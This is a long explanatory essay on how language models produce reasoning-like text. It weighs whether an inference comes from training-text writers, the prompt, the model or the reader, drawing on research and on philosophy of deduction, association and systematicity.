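# Pattern matching and deduction in language models, and what readers add to the text

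## What a language model does, and where an inference can take place

A language model is a computer program that takes text and estimates what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their output often reads like deduction, and sometimes like insight into another person. The reasoning a reader finds there may have come from the people who wrote the model's training text, the person who typed the question, the model itself, or the reader. Telling these sources apart takes some knowledge of how the text was produced.

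### From tokens to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. How words are split depends more on frequency than on meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Its predecessor, GPT-3, treated 940 as one token but split 941 into two, "9" and "41", which helps explain why such models had trouble with long sums.

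Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The cat is on the", the token "mat" gets a high probability and "because" gets almost none. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, a loop that *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out formally. Engineers call the draw sampling, and because of it one question can get two different answers. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the single steps. For three tokens:

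P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Any planning or inference in a language model happens within the computation of single tokens, or across several tokens through the text already written. There is no separate component that drafts the passage before another puts it into words.

That computation runs on a transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Transformers and next-token training have stayed remarkably constant across most major models, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an operation called attention, which computes, for each position in the text, a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds up the information held at those positions in proportion to the weights. In "Ana dropped the key because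 it was hot", a large weight from "it" back to "key" brings information about the key to the position of "it". A second operation then transforms each position's list separately, and the next layer starts from the result. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Because a language model's layers are stacked, one layer can bring a fact from the first sentence to a word in the second, and a later layer can carry the combined information to the end of the third. The architecture therefore allows a model to join two premises, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular trained model does so in this way.

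### What training adds

The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. In pretraining, the long first stage, developers run the model over existing text and check what probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A model that gave the true token a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions of steps. Nobody has to label the text, because it already includes the token the model is trying to predict.

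During training, the model receives the actual preceding text, even if its last guess was wrong. When it generates an answer, it instead receives its own earlier tokens, a difference that *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) stresses. A wrong step early in a long argument therefore stays in the input for everything that follows.

Most large developers do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for one of its model families. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other sources. A shorter stage used 100 billion tokens, including mathematics and programming problems, instructions and "thinking traces", or written-out reasoning, which the team added to prepare the model for later training. That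 later training included synthetic examples with long traces of the same kind. A recent model like this has therefore trained on an enormous number of arguments written by people, as well as some worked reasoning generated by other models.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and often on human rankings of its answers. The parameters then stay fixed, and a user can steer the model only through the prompt, the text it receives before it starts to write. If a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, the model will usually translate the fourth into French, because that is the likely continuation of the text.

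### Chain of thought and reasoning models

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that a prompt could also get a model to write out intermediate steps before answering a new problem. They included a few worked solutions in the prompt, with each step written out. They report that with eight such examples, a model of 540 billion parameters reached the best score at the time on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Other researchers got a similar effect with only the request "Let's think step by step". The intermediate text, called the chain of thought, can help because each written step becomes input for the next prediction, so the model need not get from question to answer in a single pass through its layers.

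Reasoning models do this routinely. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes its training by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on the chain of thought. The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can check the results, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as one reason for the method's rise.

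OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published many. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which was trained from a pretrained model without the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A rule-based check rewarded each answer for a correct final result and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The training signal for an answer was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers keep to the format and 4 are correct, each correct answer gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely. If instead all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

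The average AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. The answers grew longer, and "wait" began to appear often where the model went back over its steps. DeepSeek's team took this as reasoning that the model had developed by itself, which may be too generous. The team trained it without worked solutions at this stage, but the model had already been pretrained, and Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open work of this type builds on models whose earlier training data outsiders cannot inspect. They add that where the earlier data contained the test, meaningless rewards have raised scores as much as correct ones.

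The reward also did not depend on the steps. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) states that this kind of training "reinforces any reasoning trace" that ends in a correct answer. That includes traces that contain a mistake or had no bearing on the result. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not ensure that the written steps show how the model got them.

### What "trained to predict" leaves open

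The training objective of a language model does not determine what computation the model learns in order to predict the next word. People often argue that a model cannot reason because it was only trained to predict the next word, but this does not follow from the objective alone. For example, a model can predict "632" after "347 + 285 =" because that line appeared in its training text, or because its parameters have come to carry out addition. Both kinds of model would have the same low loss on that line, but they would perform differently on a sum that nobody had ever written down.

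Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write that the training objective "tells us little about how" a model meets it. They also warn against looking for one answer per model. The same network can contain memorized passages, crude rules of thumb and more rule-like procedures, so it is more useful to ask which of them handled a given task. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, makes the same point by comparing two models. One can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg, while the other does well on baking. Both predict the next token, so that description cannot explain the difference.

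Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, but that doesn't mean it cannot produce harmony. To rule out reasoning, a critic would have to show that no arrangement of next-token computations could perform it. The lack of such a proof is not evidence that models do reason. Training with rewards for correct answers doesn't settle the question either, because those rewards, like the prediction objective, score only the model's output.

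### One argument, three possible sources

Suppose a model outputs: "All of Ana's keys are brass. The key on the table is Ana's. So it is brass." The conclusion must be true if the first two sentences are, so this is a small deduction. Where did the inference take place?

A writer may have made the inference. Logic textbooks contain many exercises of this form, and one of them may include these exact sentences. A model that had memorized the passage could reproduce it without inferring anything, much like a student who has found the answer key online, to use Millière and Buckner's comparison. The writer may also be the user. If the prompt was "Give a short argument that Ana's key on the table is brass", the user had already chosen the conclusion. Or an earlier line of the prompt might mention "Ana's little brass key on the table", and the model could copy the last word from there without using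 the sentence about all her keys. These are all cases of writer-supplied reasoning, which people did and the training text or the prompt recorded.

The inference may instead have taken place in the model. In that case, the computation used both premises, that Ana's keys are brass and that the key on the table is hers, to reach "brass". If the model reasons in this sense, its conclusion should change when the premises change. Replacing "brass" with "steel" in the first sentence should change the conclusion to "steel", but a model that merely repeats the last metal mentioned would also pass this test. A better test is to change the second premise so that the key on the table is Ben's. Nothing then follows about its metal, and a model that still writes "So it is brass" was not using the second premise.

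The third candidate is the reader. Perhaps the model wrote "brass" only because no other metal appeared in the passage. The argument is still valid, and a reader who sees that the third sentence follows from the first two has made the inference, and will very likely credit the model with it. The reader's contribution is easier to see when the text leaves out a step, as in "All of Ana's keys are brass. The key on the table has a red tag. So it is brass." Someone who knows that only Ana uses red key tags will find this sensible, while a stranger will ask what the tag has to do with it. The missing step is reader-supplied reasoning, because it comes from the reader rather than the text.

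Mixed cases are probably common. A model may have learned the pattern "all of A's things are C, this thing is A's, so it is C" from thousands of human examples, then applied it to keys and brass, which no example had combined. The model carried out this inference even though the pattern came from people, just as a pupil who learned long division from a teacher still does the calculation.

The seventeen words are the same in all these cases, and the argument is flawless in each, so neither rereading the words nor judging the argument can tell the cases apart. To do that, a reader needs to see the training text, the full prompt, the model's response to altered premises, or its internal activity.

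### Two questions and a current dispute

One question is whether a system that learned by prediction can carry out an inference at all. Another is how to find out whether the good reasoning in a passage came from a writer, the model or a reader. Answering yes to the first does not settle the second, because a model that can deduce may still have copied the passage.

Specialists disagree about what a language model does and where an inference can take place. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported several of their views in July 2026. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepted that chains of thought improve results, but said that the text need not match what goes on inside the model and that one can delete much of it. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text,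 which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He compares the intermediate tokens to words that a person mumbles to jog their memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the company's model reasons as a human would, and he dismissed one set of critical results from Apple as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

The strongest evidence for Bubeck's side is a proof from May 2026, in which an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. Nobody had found a solution before, so the model cannot have simply copied one from its training text. The result is still compatible with Kambhampati's account, since a new proof can consist of familiar steps put together. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could read the model's chain of thought, but OpenAI had released a summary,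 which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. The critics' case also has a weakness. The researchers interviewed all conceded that failures, especially those of smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest commercial ones, whose workings are trade secrets.

Mitchell also talked about the people who read this text, saying, "We react to language in a way that is very anthropomorphizing." Pages of fluent "thoughts" before a correct answer readily prompt this reaction.

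## What association and deduction mean, and how to tell them apart

Kambhampati and Bubeck disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "reasoning" means. The definition matters because, as Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) points out, whether a model reasons or only writes text that looks like reasoning affects how far people can trust it and how closely they must supervise it. Psychologists and philosophers argued over the same distinction, mostly in people, for decades before language models existed.

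### Deduction and association

A deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, whatever the premises are about. Logicians call such an argument valid. "All fish can sing. A trout is a fish. So a trout can sing" is valid, even though trout can't sing. One valid form, modus ponens, is "If the block is large, it is yellow. The block is large. So it is yellow." Another, modus tollens, is "If the block is large, it is yellow. The block is not yellow. So it is not large." People find modus tollens harder. An induction, by contrast, generalizes from examples, as in "All of Ana's keys so far have been brass, so the next one will be." That may be sensible, but the next key could still be steel.

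Association is the tendency of one thing to bring up another because the two are alike or have occurred together, as "salt" brings up "pepper". Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, argued that people have both an associative system and a rule-based system. In his example, a person working out change at a cash register sometimes has the answer spring to mind and sometimes has to do the sum. In his account, the associative system reflects similarity and closeness in time, while the rule-based system works on symbols with logical content and variables. A variable is a slot that anything of the right kind can fill, like A in "all of A's keys".

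Associative prediction in a language model means producing an output because it has appeared with similar inputs before, without applying an explicitly stated rule. For example, a model might write "brass" after "Ana's key is made of" because those words often appeared together in training.

Sloman's main evidence was that people can believe two contradictory answers to one problem at the same time. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 80% to 90% chose the second, although two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. People who accept this explanation often still feel drawn to their original answer. Sloman attributed that feeling to association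 and the correction to rules.

Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, doubted this reading. Many participants take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not active in the movement, as it might in conversation, and their answer can then be correct. Gigerenzer and Regier also objected that Sloman's associative system covered too many different things, and suggested a stricter definition: an inference is associative if and only if shared features or closeness in time can account for it. Sloman himself had conceded that one can describe any apparently associative process as rule-based. Evans and Stanovich (2013) quote several other critics, including one who held that the evidence fits a single system just as well. It is therefore disputed whether people have two systems, but a single system could still reach answers in two ways.

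### Three meanings of "pattern matching"

People who say that language models only match patterns may mean that the models recall stored strings, match surface features, or match abstract form. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, offer a way to separate these meanings. They argue that both rules and similarity involve comparing a new case with something stored. The comparison can be strict, so that the case either fits or does not, or partial, so that it fits to some degree. The stored item can be as specific as the new case or more abstract.

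Suppose someone meets a large, brown, furry animal that has teeth and barks. They could apply the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", checking those two features and ignoring the rest. Or they could go by similarity, recalling the animal most like this one and calling the new animal a dog if the remembered one was a dog.

The same options apply to the argument about Ana's key from the previous section. Strict matching to a specific item amounts to a memory bank. A model that had stored the passage would complete it correctly but could not handle Ben's spoons. Partial matching to specific items relies on surface features. The model writes "brass" because the text resembles other passages about keys in which "brass" came up. This method can handle a change of wording but fails the test with Ben's key.

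In strict matching to an abstract item, by contrast, the model has learned the form "All of A's Bs are C. This B is A's. So it is C", where A, B and C can stand for anything. It checks whether the premises have this form, fills the slots and reads off the conclusion. If the first premise is about someone else's keys and this key is Ben's, the match fails and no conclusion follows. This kind of pattern matching is the same as applying a rule, and a logician would take no further step. "It is only pattern matching" is therefore an objection to a claim of reasoning only when the speaker means one of the other kinds.

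A model could also match the abstract form loosely. It might then accept "All of Ana's keys are brass. This key is brass. So it is Ana's." This argument looks much like the valid form but is a fallacy, since Ben may own brass keys too.

Behaviour does not always show which kind of matching took place. Hahn and Chater demonstrate this by turning a rule into a measure of similarity. Let R(x) be the rule's output for input x, and define the dissimilarity D of two inputs as:

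D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and 1 otherwise

With a suitable measure of similarity, a system that treats each new input like the most similar old one will give the same answers as a rule, provided it has an old example of each answer. Such a measure is artificial, but a more realistic case is the rule "at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots". Applying this rule is also a way of comparing something with a typical example, and a simple network can do it.

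Hahn and Chater separate following a rule from behaving in a way that a rule describes, to keep the distinction meaningful. Planets move as Newton's laws describe without representing those laws, whereas a motorist stops at a red light because she knows the regulation. On their view, a system reasons by rules only if it represents the rule and that representation affects what it does.

### The argument from systematicity

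In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a related problem for connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple linked units. Today's language models are also networks of this general kind. The paper starts from the observation that people who can say or think one thing can also say or think related things. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas any native speaker who can say one can say the other.

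They called this property systematicity and explained it by structure. If both thoughts consist of the same parts, put together by the same rules, then whoever can form one can form the other. In the networks they discussed, a unit that stood for "John loves the girl" had no parts, and nothing connected it to a unit for "the girl loves John", so a network could have one without the other.

The argument also applies to deduction. A person who can infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". A network without structure could make the inference with two names and with four but fail with three. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that association could not fix this, because it only models regularities in experience by "altering the probabilities of transitions among mental states". This is close to a description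 of next-token training, which came thirty years later.

Connectionists replied by building networks that represent structure in other ways, for example by spreading each part of a sentence over many units. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models by Pollack, Smolensky, Chalmers and others, and notes that it was generally unclear whether these models met the challenge. This was partly because the challenge posed a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* sets out. A network that cannot explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a symbol-manipulating machine is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

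The dilemma matters much less for language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol-manipulating machine. If training produced one inside a language model, they would have won their argument about the architecture of thought, but the model would still be deducing. Their argument does provide a way to look for failures of deduction. A system that handles one inference but fails on another of the same form and similar length is behaving as if it had a list of inferences it knows. They allowed for length because a reasoner may have the right rule and still run out of capacity on a longer argument.

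### A table of conversations and a stubborn tortoise

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the one so far and sends the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but the programmers did all the reasoning when they wrote the conversations. Block concluded that all the intelligence the machine shows is theirs.

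The machine would also pass any behavioural test that its table covers. If the user changes a premise, the machine looks up a different line, and the conclusion changes as it should. Judging reasoning by behaviour alone is therefore unreliable in principle.

One way to tell deduction from lookup is to test a model on arguments drawn from a set too large to store in a table. An example is the form "All As are Bs. All Bs are Cs. All Cs are Ds. X is an A. So X is a D." With 10,000 words to choose from for each of the five slots, there are about 10²⁰ such arguments, 17 million times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining text. A model that reliably gets randomly chosen examples right cannot have looked them up. It may still be using a shortcut, such as answering with the last category mentioned, so the test also has to include broken chains, where the conclusion doesn't follow, to rule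 that out.

Lewis Carroll's puzzle of 1895 concerns the opposite mistake, demanding that every step of an inference be written down. Achilles shows a tortoise two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a particular triangle are equal to the same thing. The tortoise accepts both, but before accepting that the two sides are equal to each other, it asks Achilles to add a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. It accepts this as well, then asks for a fourth, that if the first three are true, the conclusion is true, and so on without end. However many premises Achilles adds, the tortoise still has to infer the conclusion from them, and making that inference is different from accepting another premise.

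The computation that produces the next token has to derive the conclusion, even when the model writes "by modus ponens" in its chain of thought or the user puts the laws of logic in the prompt.

Carroll's regress also causes difficulty for Hahn and Chater, who hold that a system does not follow modus ponens merely because someone has built it into the system's procedures. A system that stores a statement of modus ponens still needs a procedure to apply it, and if that procedure has to consult another statement, the regress starts again. So every reasoner, including humans, must take some steps without consulting a rule. If a definition of deduction excluded those steps, no reasoning would count as deduction. A rule that exists only as a procedure in a model's parameters can therefore be enough for deduction.

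### People and the subject of an argument

People are imperfect at deduction, if deduction means reasoning that does not depend on what the premises are about. In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." To check the rule, one must turn over A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose A alone or A and 4, and about one in ten gets it right.

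Many more succeed when the rule is about something familiar. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox used the rule "If a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19", with cards for beer, Coke, 22 and 16. Roughly three quarters of their participants correctly chose the beer and 16 cards. The two rules have the same logical form, so the difference is a content effect, meaning that what an argument is about changes how well people reason.

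Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All birds have lungs. Robins have lungs. So robins are birds" sounds acceptable to many people, while "All birds have lungs. Cats have lungs. So cats are birds" does not, though both have the same invalid form. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

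Some researchers dispute what Wason's task measures. Gigerenzer and Regier point out that the choices psychologists had marked as errors can be correct under other formal systems, such as Bayesian reasoning about which card is likely to be most informative. On that view, people who choose A and 4 may be following a different rule rather than going by association. This defence is harder to extend to belief bias, where people are told to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

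In 2024 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues published a comparison of people and language models on three such tasks: simple inferences between sentences, judging syllogisms, and Wason's cards. The models, which dated from 2022 and 2023, showed content effects broadly like those of people, doing better when the correct answer agreed with common knowledge. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability. But it does show that a content effect alone can't prove that a system never deduces, unless it proves the same of people. Still, a person or model that accepts the argument about robins because robins are birds has not deduced the conclusion.

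### Language and logic in the brain

Language models learn from text, so it matters whether logic is part of language. To examine this, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned the brains of 29 adults. They located each person's language areas by comparing the response to sentences with the response to lists of made-up words. Of these adults, 23 then judged whether conclusions followed from premises. Some problems needed modus ponens and others the harder modus tollens.

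If the language areas carried out the deduction, harder deductions should have activated them more. Reading sentences instead of made-up words raised the signal there by about 1.55%, while going from modus ponens to the harder modus tollens changed it by −0.04%, which was not statistically significant. Several frontal and parietal areas outside the language network did respond to the difference. Because modus ponens is also a deduction, this comparison could miss activity common to both. However, both kinds of problem activated the language areas about as much as ordinary sentences with no logical content, which suggests that those areas were only processing the text.

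Half of the problems used nonsense words, as in "If the tep is ag". The language areas responded no more strongly to the versions with real words than to these. Kean and colleagues speculate that participants treated "tep" and "block" alike as variables, because the meanings made no difference to the task.

They also tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language, from extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one worked out 19 of 25 hidden rules for transforming lists of numbers and the other 39 of 40, comparable to healthy people their age. Both scored well above average for their age on a test of completing visual patterns. Two patients is a very small sample, although such severe cases are rare. The number task was inductive and the visual test mixed induction with deduction, because a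 purely deductive test in words would not have worked with these patients.

The study weakens the assumption that anything with fluent language must also have logic. In adults, at least, the two depend on different parts of the brain, and the patients could still reason logically after losing most of their language. This doesn't mean that a system trained on language cannot deduce. A language model is named for its training data, its network is not a copy of the brain's language areas, and training it to predict text does not determine what it computes. Kean and colleagues do not settle whether people need language to learn to reason. They allow that words and other symbols can help by holding intermediate results outside the head, much as David Rumelhart and colleagues suggested in 1986 about written symbols.

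### A working criterion

These cases suggest a criterion for whether a model has reasoned that can be applied without settling what thought is. A model has carried out a deduction itself if its conclusion changes as the premises require, it does equally well on other subject matter, and it can combine the inference with others in new ways. An examiner can test the first condition by changing the key's owner from Ana to Ben, and the second by replacing keys and brass with teps and ags. To test the third, the examiner can join this inference to others in an arrangement that the model's training text is very unlikely to have contained. Block's table could not meet this third condition at any feasible size.

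*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) provides a way to measure some of this. Let κ(y | x) be the probability a model gives to continuation y after text x. If a change t preserves the logic, such as swapping the order of the premises, the probabilities after x and after t(x) should differ by no more than a small amount ε. If y follows from x by a rule, κ(y | x) should be at least 1 − δ, for a small δ. Suppose a model gives "brass" a probability of 0.96 with the premises in one order and 0.91 in the other, with the lost 0.05 spread over other words. Then ε is 0.05, and δ is 0.09 for the worse order. When the subject matter changes, the correct answer does too, so the comparison is between "brass" in one version and its counterpart, say "silver", in the other.

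The results are a matter of degree, and they apply to a kind of problem rather than to a whole model. A model might meet the criterion for chains of three premises and fail it for chains of ten. Failing one version of a problem does not show that the model copied its answer to another, but a drop in accuracy when only the names change is good evidence that its answers depended partly on the names.

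Højer himself would not count success as reasoning. He describes a language model as a fixed table of probabilities, too large to write out, that maps each text to its possible continuations. He argues that any consistency in the model reflects regularities in the training data, since neither the architecture nor the training objective enforces logic. Nothing does guarantee consistency, but the same description fits any program that takes a limited amount of text and produces more, including one that proves theorems, so it cannot by itself exclude reasoning. Someone who requires a guarantee would have to look for it in the system's design, and few people would meet that standard either.

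Others would require less than a guarantee but more than correct answers. For Block, the answers must be produced in the right way, and a supporter of his view would want causal interventions on the model's internal activity to show that it combines the premises. Hahn and Chater would want evidence that the model represents the rule itself. Some philosophers would add that the premises must mean something to whoever draws the conclusion. This condition is deliberately left out of the criterion, because a deduction about teps that are ag is valid even though nobody knows what a tep is.

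## Whether next-token prediction can carry out a deduction

A sceptic can accept this criterion and still hold that no language model could ever meet it. The usual argument for that view has three premises:

1. A network that learns by predicting the next token learns only associations.
2. To deduce is to apply rules whatever the content.
3. Nothing built only from associations can apply rules whatever the content.

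It follows that the network cannot deduce. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find fault with a premise.

### Objections to the premises

The claim that the network learns only associations is true in one sense and doubtful in another. Everything a pretrained model has learned comes from which tokens followed which in its training text. If that alone makes its knowledge associative, then a general procedure for chaining premises would also be associative if the model learned it from text, and the claim does not rule out anything a model could learn from text. If an association is a stored link between particular words, the claim is about the model's parameters, and the training objective does not settle whether it is true. A model that reliably passed the test with randomly chosen chains of premises would be evidence against it. Researchers have also traced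 circuits in trained models that carry out small inferences.

If deduction meant applying rules regardless of content, hardly anyone would deduce, as Wason's card task shows. A sceptic can reply with a weaker requirement, such as that the rule work on a wide range of content the reasoner has never met. That requirement is fair, and the argument then depends on whether associations can meet it.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that next-token prediction can carry out a deduction, even with a 4-gram model, which is about the simplest associative device there is. The model is a table, with no layers or grammar, that lists which symbol comes next after each run of up to three symbols. For any Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, there is a 4-gram table that imitates it when run in a loop that reads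 from the front of a string and writes to its end. Such tables can therefore run any program, including one that proves theorems.

A table of fixed entries can treat all content alike by copying it. With 26 entries of the form "on reading a, write a", one for each letter, it can copy any name letter by letter, even one that nobody has used before, such as "tep". This gives the table something like a variable. The proof uses such entries to carry information along unchanged.

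Paul Smolensky had suggested a similar relation for the mind in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*: many associative operations running in parallel could amount, at a higher level of description, to applying rules in sequence. The textbook *Connectionism and the mind* (2002) treats logical inference as a form of pattern recognition and includes one network for judging whether arguments are valid and another for constructing derivations.

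The 4-gram proof refutes the premise as stated, but people designed the procedure that produces its tables. A sceptic can still make the narrower claim that training on ordinary text does not produce the right associations or does not lead a model to chain them. Answering this claim requires an explanation of how simple learned responses could add up to a deduction, and evidence that they do.

### Long multiplication with pencil and paper

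In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues proposed that the human mind works mainly by settling on an interpretation of a pattern, as when someone sees a line drawing of a cube as facing left or right. They then asked, "How can we do logic if our basic operations are not logical at all?" They answered that people change their surroundings, usually by writing something down, until they can solve the problem by recognizing a pattern.

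Their example was 343 × 822. Few people, if any, can see the answer at a glance, and there are 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers, too many to memorize. But someone who has learned to write the numbers one above the other can see that the first step is to put a 6 below the 3 and the 2. This changes the pattern on the page, and the new pattern prompts the next step, writing an 8 for 2 × 4. After nine single-digit products and some additions, the page shows 281,946. The person needed only the 100 single-digit products, the sums of single digits and the habit of working in columns.

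The same method works for a syllogism. Given "All A are B" and "No C are B", a person can draw a circle for A inside a larger one for B, draw a circle for C outside both, and see that no A are C. With practice, people can imagine the drawing instead. Rumelhart and colleagues thought this was the main way people solve such problems in their heads.

For a language model, the text already written serves the same purpose as the page on which a person works out a calculation. The chapter was admittedly speculative. It described two networks that simulated a game of tic-tac-toe by responding to each other's moves, but none that did long multiplication. It also noted that people rarely invent new ways of writing problems down and usually get them from their culture. A model that multiplies in columns may do the calculation itself, but writers supplied the method.

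### Why intermediate steps help

Writing out steps can improve a model's answer even though it adds no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, traced the benefit to the way text groups facts. A Wikipedia page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages mention France together with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has often seen instead of one it has rarely seen.

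In terms of probability, if A affects C only through B, then:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B

Suppose the street is wet with probability 0.9 when it rains, and the bus is late with probability 0.8 on a wet street and 0.1 on a dry one. If rain affects the bus only through the street, the probability of a late bus in the rain is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Someone can calculate this without any data that records rain and late buses together.

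Prystawski and colleagues proved that such steps reduce bias in a simple case, a chain of variables in which the training data only shows neighbours together. They then trained small transformers from scratch on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. The training text listed values such as "X42=1" for a small neighbourhood of related variables at a time. For 25 strongly related pairs in each world, the two variables never appeared together.

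The models estimated these missing pairs much better when they first generated values for other variables. Steps they chose themselves helped about as much as the ideal steps, but irrelevant variables did not help. Intermediate steps also did not help much when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once. When the neighbourhoods grouped largely unrelated variables, the models had no reliable relationships to combine. A model trained on full samples, which included the missing pairs, needed more than three times as much training data to predict them without steps as well as the models trained on small neighbourhoods did with steps.

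If every probability is 0 or 1, the formula becomes a chained deduction: if A then B, and if B then C, so if A then C. However, these models had learned links between particular variables. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a next-token predictor can combine known facts in new ways, but it did not test whether such a predictor can apply a rule to unfamiliar content.

### Reasoning as a path through a graph

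In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) ask how a model can learn to write long chains of reasoning when its training text contains only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. They argue that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are two ends of a spectrum, and that a model's place on it depends on how much of the preceding text it needs to predict the next token.

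If the next token depends only on the last c tokens, we can draw each possible run of c tokens as a point, with an arrow to every run produced by dropping its first token and adding one at the end. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and c = 4, there are 16 points, and arrows lead from 0110 to 1100 and 1101. This is a de Bruijn graph, and a chain of thought is a path through it. Nadgir and colleagues keep only arrows that point forward in some fixed order, so that every path runs from a starting point to an answer without repeating a point. A model that has learned all the arrows can follow a path it has never seen, much as someone who knows every junction in a town can follow a new route.

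Their three theorems concern how much a model has to see. They count a path as covered if each of its links has appeared in at least one training example. Let |E| be the number of links, and suppose that the training examples are complete paths drawn at random. Theorem 1 limits P_ε, the expected number of examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths:

P_ε ≤ |E| / ε

An argument with ten layers of ten possible statements, where each statement can lead to any of the ten in the next layer, has 100 links in each of the nine gaps between layers. That makes 900 links but 10¹⁰ complete paths. To cover 95% of the paths, ε is 0.05, and at most 900 / 0.05 = 18,000 random examples are expected to suffice, which is fewer than two in every million paths. The bound works because links that are still missing after many random examples tend to belong to few paths. It is also higher than necessary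 here. Each link lies on one path in 100, so about 520 examples would already bring the expected share of uncovered paths below 5%.

Theorem 2 shows that links can be vastly outnumbered by paths in de Bruijn graphs too. Let V be the number of different tokens and m a small number that depends on how many starting points and answers there are. For a suitable ordering of the points:

number of paths ≥ Σ C(V − 2m, t)^c, summed over t from 0 to V − 2m

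number of links ≤ V^c × (V + 1) / 2

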